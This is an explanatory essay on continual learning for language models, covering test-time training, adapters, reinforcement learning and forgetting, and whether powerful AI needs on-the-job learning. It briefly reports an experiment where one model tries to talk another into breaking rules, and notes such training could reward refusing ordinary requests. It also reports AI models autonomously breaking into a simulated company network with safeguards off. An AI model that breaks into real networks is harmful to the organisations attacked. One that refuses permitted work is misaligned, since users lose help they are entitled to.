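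The most relevant test required a model to learn two languages, Kalamang and Manchu, one after the other from material in its context. Researchers adapted existing Llama 3 models by letting some of their layers update at several speeds. When an ordinary Llama model had to handle both languages, it lost most of what it had gained from the material. The adapted model, with three extra levels of memory, did almost as well with both languages as the ordinary model had when it learned each one separately. The test measured whether a model could keep one skill while learning another, but only within a single context.

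HOPE also did best at learning new categories in sequence, such as types of customer request at a bank. It was worse than a standard model at exact recall. When the team trained both from scratch and hid a long random code in 16,000 tokens of text, HOPE found the code 25% of the time and the standard model found it 41% of the time.

### Keeping the gist and losing the password

The end-to-end method of Tandon and colleagues simplifies the training target. Part of the network learns to predict the next token, as in pretraining, instead of a module learning to match keys to values. Attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, the algorithm updates some of the weights in the last quarter of the network's layers. Each layer that changes is paired with one that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

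These updates worked well only when the network had been trained for them. In a small experiment on networks without attention, updating an ordinarily trained network while it read helped only slightly, but a network trained for the updates did almost as well as one with full attention. This suggests that developers can't simply switch on learning in a finished model and expect it to work well.

On books of 128,000 tokens, the end-to-end model predicted the text slightly better than a standard model of the same size and processed the input 2.7 times faster. But it found a password hidden in the text only 6% of the time, compared with 99% for the standard model. Tandon and colleagues compare the model to a student who forgets the first word of a lecture but keeps the intuition. A memory that compresses what it reads tends to lose details that look unimportant, such as a random password. Losing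 such details would be fine when learning a host's taste in jokes, but not when remembering an invoice number, which the harness could save in a note.

The better predictions are also weaker evidence of learning than they seem. Most of the advantage came early in the text, some of it in the first 1,000 tokens, before the model had made any update. This is probably because its starting weights don't have to suit everything that might come later, so they can be better at predicting what comes first. Near the end of the text, where the model had learned most, the advantage was small. So the updates seem to have made up for the missing attention without teaching the model much more than attention would have.

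Training such a model is also slow, taking 3.4 times as long as training a standard one on texts of 8,000 tokens. One way to reduce the training time is to start from an existing model. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes an "in-place" method from Feng and colleagues that updates weights in layers the model already has. The paper itself changes the target, so that the memory learns to predict the network's own internal representation of the next position. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) adds questions about earlier material during training, to teach the network to store what it will need later.

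### How much has anyone shown?

The table lists the largest model and the longest text in the main experiments.

| Design | Largest model, in weights | Longest text, in tokens | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time training layers | 1.3 billion | 32,000 | Predicting text |
| Titans | 760 million | Over 2 million | Predicting text, recall |
| Cartridges | 8 billion | 484,000 | Questions about a text, a new language |
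| HOPE | 8 billion (adapted), 1.3 billion (from scratch) | 10 million | Recall, new categories, two new languages |
| End-to-end training | 3 billion | 128,000 | Predicting text, recall |

Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning was not a breakthrough and that the idea was already around. He thought it was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less." People still have to supply neatly packaged data and carefully arrange which parts of the system update and when. He added that when several parts learn at once, it is hard to know which one caused a mistake.

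Behrouz and colleagues agree that they haven't solved forgetting in general. They regard forgetting as a natural result of limited capacity, since a network has to lose something to make room for new information. When an investor asked Ali Behrouz whether the work was enough for continual learning, he said it might be, "but I doubt that." The two-language result is better than "a little bit less" suggests, but Liu's larger point is still right, because the researchers chose the languages, the material and the order, whereas an employee has to notice what needs learning.

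The roboticist Chris Paxton made the other common criticism, that HOPE is tiny compared with the leading models and "far from use on anything more than toy tasks." Some evidence suggests that the benefits grow with size. On common-sense tests, HOPE's lead over a standard model rose from about two points at 760 million weights to nearly five at 1.3 billion, although the larger models were also trained on more than three times as much text. The end-to-end method's lead in prediction shrank as models grew, then levelled off from about 760 million weights. We can't infer much from either trend about a model a thousand times larger.

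Recent experiments haven't closed that gap. *Universal Test-Time Training* (October 2026) tested models with 124 million and 760 million weights on texts of 32,000 tokens. It measured prediction and recall separately, because a model can improve at one without improving at the other. Companies often keep their models' designs secret, so one may have gone further without publishing its results.

When the memory is a single grid of weights, the method of Sun and colleagues becomes an older design called DeltaNet. Tandon and colleagues note that a large model called Kimi Linear includes a descendant of DeltaNet, so a memory that changes with the text can work at large scale. But that alone doesn't make the model a continual learner, because the memory starts afresh with each new text.

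### When the session ends

In most of these designs, skills typically don't carry over once the memory is cleared. For this reason, *ATLAS* (2025), a successor to Titans, uses the name "test-time memorization". Behrouz and colleagues likewise class test-time training as a form of in-context learning. By that reasoning, a network's weights can change while it runs and still return to their starting values when the memory is cleared.

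Developers could save each user's changed weights and load them next time, but storage is again a problem. In the end-to-end model with 760 million weights, 88 million can change. If the share were the same in a model with a trillion weights, each user's copy would take up about 230 gigabytes. Developers would probably need to use a smaller memory, which would hold less.

A saved memory can also fade until it is no longer useful. With a decay of 0.001 per token, 37% of a lesson remains after 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% after 10,000. The network can learn to set the decay lower for important material, but only if its training rewards remembering over such long periods, which training on books and web pages seldom does. These texts also rarely show someone attempting a job, getting it wrong, receiving a correction and doing better the following week, so training on them does little to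 teach a network how to learn from a job.

HOPE's slow blocks are probably the best place in these designs to store lasting knowledge. To test this, researchers could teach the model Kalamang from a textbook, clear the fast parts of its memory, give it a week of unrelated work, and then ask it to translate without the textbook.

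## Training a deployed model on its own experience

Developers can keep training a finished model's ordinary weights on what happens while people use it, instead of adding something like HOPE's slow blocks. Cursor already does this with its coding model, Composer, and researchers are looking for ways to do it with fewer examples and less forgetting.

### The loop and its weak points

The process is a loop. The harness records what the model did, and a person or a program turns the records into a training signal, such as a reward or a corrected answer. An algorithm then updates the weights, and the developer checks the new version for damage before it replaces the old one. Cursor, which uses reinforcement learning, can repeat this loop every five hours.

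Every step can go wrong, starting with the records, which show what happened after the model's action but not what would have happened after a different one. GRPO, a popular form of reinforcement learning, needs that comparison. It has the model attempt the same task several times and rewards each attempt according to how far its score is above or below the group's average. A test program can repeat a task, but a customer who has just received a refund won't request it again, so the records contain only one attempt.

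The training signal may also come too late or be wrong. A programmer may accept code that crashes a week later, by which time a developer who updates the model every five hours could have released more than 30 new versions. The update itself can overwrite old skills, and the check may not detect the loss. Suppose a model solves 80% of 1,000 test problems. Chance alone typically moves such a score by about 1.3 points, so the developer couldn't tell whether an update had lowered it by a tenth of a point. Five such updates a day would lower the score by five points in ten days. Comparing each version with a much older one would reveal the decline, but only in skills that the test covers.

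Replacing the model also makes the existing records gradually less suitable for training, because they come from the old version and the new one would make different mistakes.

Even a working loop may not provide everything people want from continual learning. The essay *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* argues that adding users' sessions to the training data for each release improves a model's general knowledge of the world, but not its memory of what has happened to it. Composer might get better at fixing a certain kind of bug without remembering that it saw one in a particular team's code yesterday. Saved notes could supply that memory, so the objection applies mainly to relying on retraining alone.

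### Changing fewer weights

The most common way to make updates cheaper is a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. A layer of a network stores its weights in a large grid, W. The algorithm leaves W alone and trains two thin grids, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W:

adapted grid = W + scale × B × A

If the weight matrix W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. In an adapter of rank 8, the matrix B has 8 columns and the matrix A has 8 rows, so together they contain 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. The low rank limits what the adapter can learn, because every row of the product BA is a mixture of A's eight rows. A developer can store a separate adapter for each customer, and can undo the training by removing the adapter.

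While an adapter is switched on, though, it can affect the model's answers even to questions unrelated to the adapter's training. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 trivia facts, one after another. Its score on a different set of general-knowledge questions fell by 89% when they updated all the weights and by 71% when they used LoRA.

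With their own method, which learned at least as much, the score fell by 11%. It needs a model with a memory layer, a pool of a million slots that the model learns to use during pretraining. For each token, the layer looks up the slots that match best and reads only those, 32 at a time. Updating every slot that the model reads still causes a lot of forgetting, because some slots help with almost everything, such as grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore rank the slots with a formula from document search:

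score = share of reads in the new material × ln( / (background batches that read the slot + 1))

The background is 1,000 batches of ordinary pretraining text. Suppose one slot gets 10% of the reads for a new fact, but 900 of the background batches also read it. Its score is 0.10 × ln(1,001/901), or about 0.01. Another slot gets 4% of the reads, but nine background batches read it, so its score is 0.04 × ln(1,001/10), or about 0.18. The algorithm ranks the second slot higher for changing because little else depends on it. Changing the 500 highest-scoring slots at each step was enough for the model to learn the trivia facts.

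This is a large improvement, but the method is well suited to trivia, because a fact about one person or place can plausibly fit into a few rarely used slots. A skill such as judging which jokes a host will like may depend on slots the model uses all the time. Developers would also have to include the memory layer from the start or find a way to add one to an existing model.

### A model that writes its own study notes

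Besides choosing which weights to change, a developer must choose what to train on. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model on short passages, then asked it questions about them without showing the text. The model answered 32.7% correctly before this training and only 33.5% after it.

The method, SEAL, has a model learn from its own notes, as students often learn more from theirs than from rereading a chapter. The model reads a passage and lists its implications, and an algorithm trains an adapter on the passage and the list. The adapted model then answers questions about the passage. To improve the notes, an outer loop has the model write five lists for each passage, trains a separate copy on each, and finds which copy scores best. It then trains the model to write more lists like the one used to train that copy.

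| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own notes | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and notes after SEAL's training | 47.0% | 43.8% |

After two rounds of this training, a model with 7 billion weights wrote notes at least as useful to it as those of GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. The researchers also had a smaller model choose its own training settings for ARC puzzles. Its choices led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, up from 20% before it had practised choosing. But this test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers picked because they could all be solved using a setting designed by people.

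SEAL takes a lot of computation because testing each list means training and questioning a copy of the model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. With 50 passages and five lists for each, one round needs 250 tests, or two to three hours if they run one after another. The outer loop also needs questions with known answers, which a deployed model's experience doesn't usually include. When the team applied a series of updates to the same model, its scores on earlier passages gradually fell. The outer loop had rewarded learning the current passage but not remembering earlier ones.

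### Why reinforcement learning tends to forget less

The kind of training also affects how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained models with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools. Some learned by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and others by reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct answers. The two methods could reach similar scores on the new task, but supervised fine-tuning considerably lowered scores on unrelated tests, most of all after training on mathematics. Reinforcement learning left those scores almost unchanged. A model that controls a simulated robot arm showed the same pattern.

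Their explanation depends on how far training moves the model's answers from the ones it used to give. They measure this with the KL divergence, one version of which is:

KL divergence = sum over answers of new probability × ln(new probability / old probability)

Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 60% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 30%. If all the example answers use method B, imitating them perfectly gives B a probability of 1, and the divergence is ln(1/0.1), or 2.3. The model could also become perfect by dropping its wrong answers and keeping A and B in their old ratio of six to one, with a divergence of only 0.36. Reinforcement learning tends towards solutions like this because it is on-policy, meaning the model learns from its own answers, and most of its right answers already use method A.

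In a small experiment with images of digits, the divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method the team used. For language models the figure was 71%. The team also tested the explanation on the digits by using supervised fine-tuning with the correct labels that would change the model's answers least. That model forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. So the advantage of reinforcement learning comes from staying close to the old answers, and a developer could get the same advantage in other ways.

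Another group had suggested that reinforcement learning forgets less because it also learns from wrong answers, by making them less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested an on-policy method that doesn't do this, and it still preserved old skills well. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026), a theoretical study of a very simple model, adds that even correct examples can cause forgetting, because a model that imitates them also has to fit their style.

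Reinforcement learning can still destroy skills, even when the training problems stay the same. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) traces this to how methods like GRPO compare attempts. If every attempt at a problem succeeds, no attempt is better than average, so the model learns nothing from it. Once the model has mastered a problem, later updates from other problems can therefore weaken the skill. If success becomes rare enough, every attempt will usually fail, and the model again learns nothing. For example, a model that now solves a problem 1% of the time has only about an 8% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts.

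To isolate this effect, the team collected successful answers from a reinforcement learning run and trained two fresh copies of the original model on them, one in the original order and the other in random order. The copy trained in the original order forgot more in all six settings. The difference was largest for a small Llama model learning to program. On average, the original-order copy finished 12.4 points below its best earlier result on each problem, while the shuffled copy finished 4.3 points below. Replaying old successes during reinforcement learning reduced the forgetting. A deployed model may need such replay even more, because its users decide which tasks come up and some may not recur for months.

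### When the teacher is the same model

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but people at work more often give a correction or show how to do something. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to learn from a demonstration while staying on-policy. The same model is used as both student and teacher. The student gets only the task, while the teacher also gets the demonstration in its context window. The student writes an answer, and at each position in it the algorithm compares the probabilities that the student and teacher give to each possible next token. It then adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

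The method trains a model to do without a demonstration what it can already do when shown one. In one test, a model with 7 billion weights had to choose the right software command for a request. It succeeded 42% of the time without a demonstration and 100% of the time with one. The model acts as the teacher when shown a demonstration, and its KL divergence from the original model was then only about half that of a model trained to imitate the demonstrations.

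The same study used about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia text to teach the model about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after its pretraining data ended.

| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| More pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| The right article in context | 91% | 100% |

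The indirect questions, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid in 2025, are the more interesting test because they require the model to use a fact in a way the training questions didn't. The model could also learn three skills in sequence and keep each one, whereas a model trained with supervised fine-tuning lost most of a skill once training moved on to the next.

Self-distillation needs about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and takes about four times as long. Its success also depends on how well the model learns in context. At 3 billion weights, the teacher was too weak and supervised fine-tuning worked better, but self-distillation led by four points at 7 billion and seven at 14 billion. That trend is encouraging for much larger models. But if Byrnes is right that a frozen model can't understand linear algebra from a textbook in its context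 window, a teacher that had only the textbook couldn't pass on that understanding.

Students also pick up odd habits from the teacher. Some began answers with "Based on the text..." when there was no text, because the teacher's answers began that way. *iSDFT* (2026) argues more generally that the method wrongly treats the teacher's response as the complete solution, when it may only show a direction for improvement. If the student is trained on a user's mistaken correction, it will adopt the mistake in full.

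### An adapter in under a second

Training on each new lesson takes time, so Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network, to predict the result of that training. It reads a document and immediately produces an adapter. They trained it on a large collection of documents until models with its adapters gave much the same answers as models with the documents in their context.

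On one set of long documents, the team compared it with ordinary distillation, which trains a separate adapter for each document. Each score is a percentage of the model's score with the document in its context window.

| Method | Relative score | Time per document |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation using the actual test question | 90.1% | 40 seconds |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 85.7% | 0.2 seconds |
| Distillation using 25 generated questions | 74.5% | 465 seconds |

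The method in the top row has an unfair advantage, since in practice nobody knows a user's questions in advance. The hypernetwork was more accurate than the realistic alternative and about 2,000 times faster. In another test, it stored a number hidden in a text of 40,000 tokens almost perfectly, although the model could normally read only 8,000 tokens and the hypernetwork had trained on texts of at most 256.

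These are mostly tests of remembering a document. An agent that learns from experience would also accumulate thousands of adapters, and Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Latent Merger* that storing one for every document may be unsustainable. They merge the hypernetwork's intermediate results before it produces an adapter, which worked better than merging finished adapters. *vSFT* (2026) uses generated adapters to change an agent's weights in response to spoken-style comments from a supervisor, which is closer to the case of the podcast host who offers three corrections a week.

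### Putting the loop into service

In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built a complete training loop that a developer can connect to an existing agent by changing one line of code. As the agent works, the system stores its attempts and their rewards in a replay buffer. A separate process repeatedly picks random batches from the buffer, trains an adapter on them, and loads the new adapter into the running model. Each real situation happens only once, so the system can't use GRPO, but it can learn from each stored attempt many times.

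In the test, a model had to follow a set of complicated rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them and changed its tactics as the first improved. There were 100 scenarios, in five groups of 20. An untrained model with 8 billion weights followed the rules 27.2% of the time, or 24.1% with past examples added to its context window. After training through the loop, the best result was 49.0% with an ordinary reinforcement learning method and 75.2% with SDPO, which combines reinforcement learning with self-distillation.

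That final score includes scenarios the model had trained on. On groups it hadn't reached yet, SDPO averaged 61.2%, compared with 28.3% for examples in context, so most of the improvement transferred. This is impressive for 100 scenarios and two graphics processors. But an automatic check provided a clear reward every time, and the measure of forgetting covered only earlier scenarios of the same kind, so a model that learned to resist manipulation by refusing ordinary requests more often could still have scored well.

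The age of the records also mattered in the experiment. With one of the ordinary methods, keeping each record for longer improved results, up to 25 updates. At 50, training collapsed because too many of the records came from earlier versions of the model, which behaved differently from the current one. SDPO still worked at 50 updates, which let it learn more from each record.

Another approach divides the learning between notes and weights. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) alternate between reinforcement learning and GEPA, the prompt-rewriting method. Every six training steps, GEPA produces four or eight prompts, and the model then practises each problem under every prompt. The prompts can hold details of the current task, so the model can reach the same score with smaller changes to its weights.

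The combined method needed a third as many training steps as reinforcement learning alone to reach the same accuracy on two of three tasks, and about 70% as many on the third. It helped most when the task changed. The researchers trained a model for 200 steps on checking facts, then 200 on predicting the output of computer programs, then 200 on physics. In the second stage, reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy from 18.5% to at most 21.1%, while the combined method reached 39.8%.

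A separate test suggests that plasticity partly explains the difference. A model trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning and then on fact-checking fell to about 0% within 40 steps and stayed there. A model that had learned mathematics by the combined method then learned fact-checking about as well as an untrained one. So even if a method causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, the model may not remain able to learn. The comparison favours the combined method in one respect, because GEPA uses another model to read the full transcripts, including error messages, while ordinary reinforcement learning uses only a score.

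### Different changes need different updates

Most of these studies use their own tasks, which makes the methods hard to compare. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington et al., 2026) tests eight methods with the same procedure, mostly on one model with 8 billion weights. GEPA and ACE change only text. Supervised fine-tuning and self-distillation learn from examples, and GRPO and SDPO use reinforcement learning. Cartridges and in-place test-time training compress material into a small trainable component. The model goes through several stages in a fixed order, and after each one the researchers test it on every stage, including later ones.

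When the stages were unrelated subjects (software tools, then finance, then biology), self-distillation did best and was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above the untrained model's. GEPA quickly improved at finance by almost 40%, but lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage. The model's weights hadn't changed, but GEPA had rewritten the prompt to suit biology. Saving a separate prompt for each subject could avoid this.

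The second setting involved facts that changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. A good learner should revise those facts and leave others alone. After the researchers fixed two problems with the test, self-distillation neither reduced the model's accuracy on unchanged facts nor taught it the new ones. GRPO and SDPO reached about 0.22 on the final month's changes, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. Before the fixes, self-distillation's score on unchanged facts had fallen from about 0.30 to 0.15, but many of the "changes" were only differences in formatting, and the scoring gave no credit for answers that were nearly right. Most of that drop disappeared when both problems were fixed.

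This looks inconsistent with the 89% that self-distillation achieved on the disaster articles. One likely reason is that the model here made a single pass through 500 facts, in about 16 updates. Harrington and colleagues also used the model from the previous stage as the teacher, which would tend to keep the student closer to its old beliefs. Their result is better evidence about brief, light training than about what self-distillation can do with more training.

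In the third setting, the model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether their shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Each stage was one year, from 2015 to 2020. The signal in any one report is very weak, so a method has to find patterns that last across years. GRPO got worse, probably because it reinforced answers that had been right by luck. Self-distillation raised accuracy on future years from around 50% without training to about 62%. I wouldn't rely much on the exact figure, because by the end only one future year was left, with 50 test reports.

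In the last setting, an agent performed chains of actions in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. ACE's notes raised a larger model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Supervised fine-tuning raised the smaller model's from 0% to 40%, but the training examples were a larger model's successful attempts rather than its own experience. The fine-tuned model succeeded on only 6.7% of ten-step chains.

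No method did best in every setting, and Harrington and colleagues conclude that different kinds of change need different kinds of update. A larger model could change the ranking, but the conflict would remain, because a model should replace an old belief at once when it receives a new fact but barely adjust that belief after a noisy result. The researchers knew which kind of change was coming. A deployed bookkeeping system would receive only a client's correction to an entry, and would have to infer whether the tax rules had changed, this client was an exception, or the client had made a mistake.

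## Whether AI needs continual learning to become powerful

No current method could reliably work out what the bookkeeping client's correction meant, but AI may become very powerful without such a method. Fast and lasting learning might be enough to give an AI almost any skill without being necessary, because developers might find other ways to supply many of the same skills.

The answer also depends on the AI's task. Breaking into a company's network and replacing its accountant both take a lot of ability, but an attack may be over in a day, while the accountant's job goes on for years.

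### Patel's dilemma

By late 2025, an industry was building practice environments where models learned tasks such as using a web browser or building a financial forecast in Excel. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued that this made little sense for anyone who expected AGI soon. If models will soon learn on the job, he reasoned, there is no point in teaching them Excel in advance. If they won't, AGI isn't close, because people can do their jobs without first rehearsing every program they might need. He quoted Beren Millidge, who compared the industry to an earlier era of AI, when developers paid experts to turn their reasoning into code. The effort going into examples made Millidge think AGI was somewhat further away.

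The spending is weaker evidence of what the companies believe than Patel suggests. Suppose teaching a model Excel costs $10 million and the skill then earns $1 million a month. The developer gets its money back in ten months, so the training is worth paying for even if a human-like learner arrives in two years.

The other half of the dilemma, that an AI can't do whole jobs without learning on the job, is stronger. Many tasks are specific to one workplace, as the biologist's was, and Patel points out that they also vary from day to day within one job. He also rejects the idea that businesses are merely slow to adopt AI. Companies hire people all the time, he argues, and a truly human-like AI would be easier to bring in than a person, because it could read all of a company's files in minutes and the company could copy one that had already proved itself.

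This suggests that the models of 2025 lacked something important, but not necessarily continual learning. Commenting on Patel's June essay, Greenblatt observed that AI was then worse at programming than people who had only three hours for a task. Nobody learns much about a job in three hours, so something else was holding the models back. Developers have since fixed much of it. A January 2026 forecast of how long a software task AI could complete by the end of the year already looked too cautious by early March (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). The models had improved through training, without spending months in a job.

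### Supplying the skills in advance

Nathan Lambert called continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle so tempting that it distracts researchers from more useful work. According to Transformer, he thought developers only needed to keep scaling up their systems. Zvi Mowshowitz claimed more modestly that models stuck at roughly their 2025 level without continual learning would still have "a transformational impact". He expected people to reorganise work around what the models did well, instead of waiting for a model that fitted an existing job. For instance, a model could tidy a podcast's transcripts and find possible clips, leaving the final cut to the editor.

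Patel accepts that teaching a model common tools once, during training, is efficient. He objects to doing the same for skills that only one workplace needs, such as spotting macrophages on one laboratory's slides. But whether those skills are worth teaching in advance depends on the price. If a training process would save the laboratory $2,000 a year and engineers would charge $20,000 to build it, nobody will build it. If AI agents can build it for $200, it pays for itself in about five weeks.

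The comment on Patel's December essay about collectives of AI agents describes how this could work on a large scale. Such a collective would talk to customers, notice that it lacks some skill, do the work of thousands of engineers to build practice environments, and train an updated model. Each model could be frozen while in use, but the collective would keep learning. It would need better environments than developers have now. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) writes that countless researchers agree that much of what they buy is of very low quality, although he thinks many of the faults are clearly fixable.

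### How long a lesson waits for the next model

A developer that releases a new model every few months already learns as an organisation. Its main disadvantage is delay, since an employee could use a lesson the next morning. Suppose the developer releases a model every four months and spends the last two months before each release training and testing it. A lesson that comes up at a random time would take four months on average to reach a released model, with two months until the next training run and two more until the release.

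Developers may also delay releasing a finished model. Patel notes in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that Anthropic was using its model Mythos internally from February 2026 but released it to the public only in June. He expects companies to release their best models sooner once models learn mainly from use, because a four-month wait would give competitors four months of extra experience.

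The delay matters less the longer a lesson stays useful. If a change in tax law will last ten years, a four-month delay takes up about 3% of that time. The model will learn a quirk of a three-month project only after the project has ended, and it may never learn a host's taste in jokes, because the developer has no reason to train on it.

Delays also add up when each lesson depends on the one before. Someone who learns a client's filing system on Monday can use it on Tuesday to discover that two accounts overlap. If a developer had to train a model on each lesson before it could learn the next, ten lessons would take ten releases, or 40 months. Cursor's five-hour cycle would cut that to about two days. Saved notes help too, but only with lessons that the model can write down and understand later.

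### What frozen models did in late 2026

In April 2026, the investment firm a16z described a growing belief among researchers that a context window is enough only when the pieces of an answer already exist somewhere. On this view, models would need to change their weights for novel mathematics, security work against an opponent, and knowledge people can't put into words. Results from the following months are relevant to the first two.

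The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on one line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that a research version of Claude tried to prove the hypothesis in August and failed, but raised the share of zeros known to lie on this line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Anthropic didn't expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof, but Claude and Levent Alpoge had one three months later.

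Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that on November 23 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The problem concerns two similar quantities calculated from a grid of numbers. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For large grids, both formulas are far too long to use when written out in full. The determinant has a well-known shortcut, and the proofs show that the permanent has no comparable one.

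As far as anyone outside the companies knows, the models' weights stayed fixed while they worked on these problems. Anthropic may have trained a better Claude between August and November, but that would be ordinary retraining.

The proofs don't show that a model can do without memory. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the Riemann proof filled more than 250,000 pages. At ten tokens a line, the 17.4 million lines of its first version would fill a million-token context window 174 times, so most of it must have been in files at any given moment. Lean files also make exceptionally good notes because, unlike the banking agent's WHEN–THEN rules, they contain only results that the computer has checked, each with the exact conditions under which it applies.

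So a16z's claim about novel mathematics was too broad. A narrower version may still be true, since the philosopher Toby Ord sees very little evidence so far that AI can ask powerful questions or discover new fields. Byrnes also doubts that a frozen model can do this kind of work. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, quotes Ord and replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

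### Danger without learning on the job

The evidence from security is more worrying. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 1, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported results on its hardest simulated company network. The network was well protected, and its designers had not planted a way in. Both OpenAI models compromised it without help in every completed run, and both did original security research in the process. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

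The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, the institute thinks the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for their cyber abilities. An attacker could run copies against many companies at once, without any copy learning from the others, so it would be a mistake to wait for continual learning before worrying about such attacks.

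The test also complicates Patel's point about workplaces. To break into an unfamiliar network, a model must learn a lot about one organisation, such as which machines exist and which accounts can reach them. But it can find these things out by looking, and it can try a password and get an immediate result. A podcast host's taste isn't stored on any machine, so a model can learn it only by trying things and hearing what the host thinks.

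The security test would be more informative about learning if it included live defenders who noticed the attack and changed their methods, because the attacker would then have to adapt. A frozen model might adapt within one session, but a year-long campaign against a team that studied each attempt would come much closer to requiring lasting learning.

In August 2026, the forecaster at Planned Obsolescence scored the January predictions. AI was well ahead of them in mathematics, but other long tasks were still beyond it. It clearly couldn't organise a wedding for 100 guests, which involves finding a venue, negotiating with caterers and keeping a seating chart up to date. The forecaster blames poor reliability and judgement, so it isn't clear that continual learning would fix this.

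Games are a better test, because the player has to improve over many hours. In June, Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, which may be close to what a ten-year-old would need. But no AI had matched a top player with 50 hours of practice at *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game where the player has to build a good deck during each run. That comparison isn't quite fair, since the AI systems probably hadn't practised for as long.

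A model can also get better at hard problems without becoming more useful. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had gained intelligence but "took steps back on many forms of usefulness", and he kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most of his own work. This is one user's opinion, but solving famous problems and helping with everyday work are evidently different skills.

### A researcher that builds the missing learner

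If AI could do AI research, it might invent continual learning itself. Research ability would then be a rival candidate for the keystone capability, since an AI that was good enough at research could build whatever ability AI still lacked.

In December 2025, Patel called it "super implausible" that an AI without a child's ability to learn would solve the problem, which people had worked on for most of a century. By November 2026, he thought AI might match the best human researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

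AI's progress in mathematics did much to change Patel's mind. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, so an AI that only settles conjectures does just part of their job. AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better, and they can find out by running an experiment. Patel therefore thinks the persistence and wide knowledge of existing ideas that let AI solve so many mathematical problems will be even more useful in AI research.

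There is already some evidence of this. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. If so, its models would be improving at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. METR's estimate of the current pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how it analyses the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

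Lambert expects a similar acceleration but a different result. He thinks AI could automate research on the design and training data of models like today's within two or three years, and that models will be superhuman at the engineering. But he doesn't expect this to make them "dramatically different in nature", as a model that learned like a human presumably would be.

Much of this disagreement is about whether an automated researcher could tell that it was making progress. In an objection that Patel discusses, Cindy Wu argues that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a measure that a system can't cheat. Patel replies that good measures exist, such as how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. ARC-AGI-3 already measures that, so an automated researcher could try thousands of designs and keep those that learn new games in the fewest actions.

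Retention is harder to measure quickly than learning efficiency. To find out whether a system still performs its job well after six months of learning, a researcher has to wait six months or simulate them. A simulated office can compress six months into a day, but the researcher has to know which parts of office life matter. Learning efficiency may therefore improve well before retention does.

### Does either ability depend on the other?

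An AI that learned quickly and kept what it learned could probably learn to do research, even if it lacked that skill at first. Many AI experiments give clear results within hours or days, so it could get the experience it needed, although it would also need a great deal of computing power.

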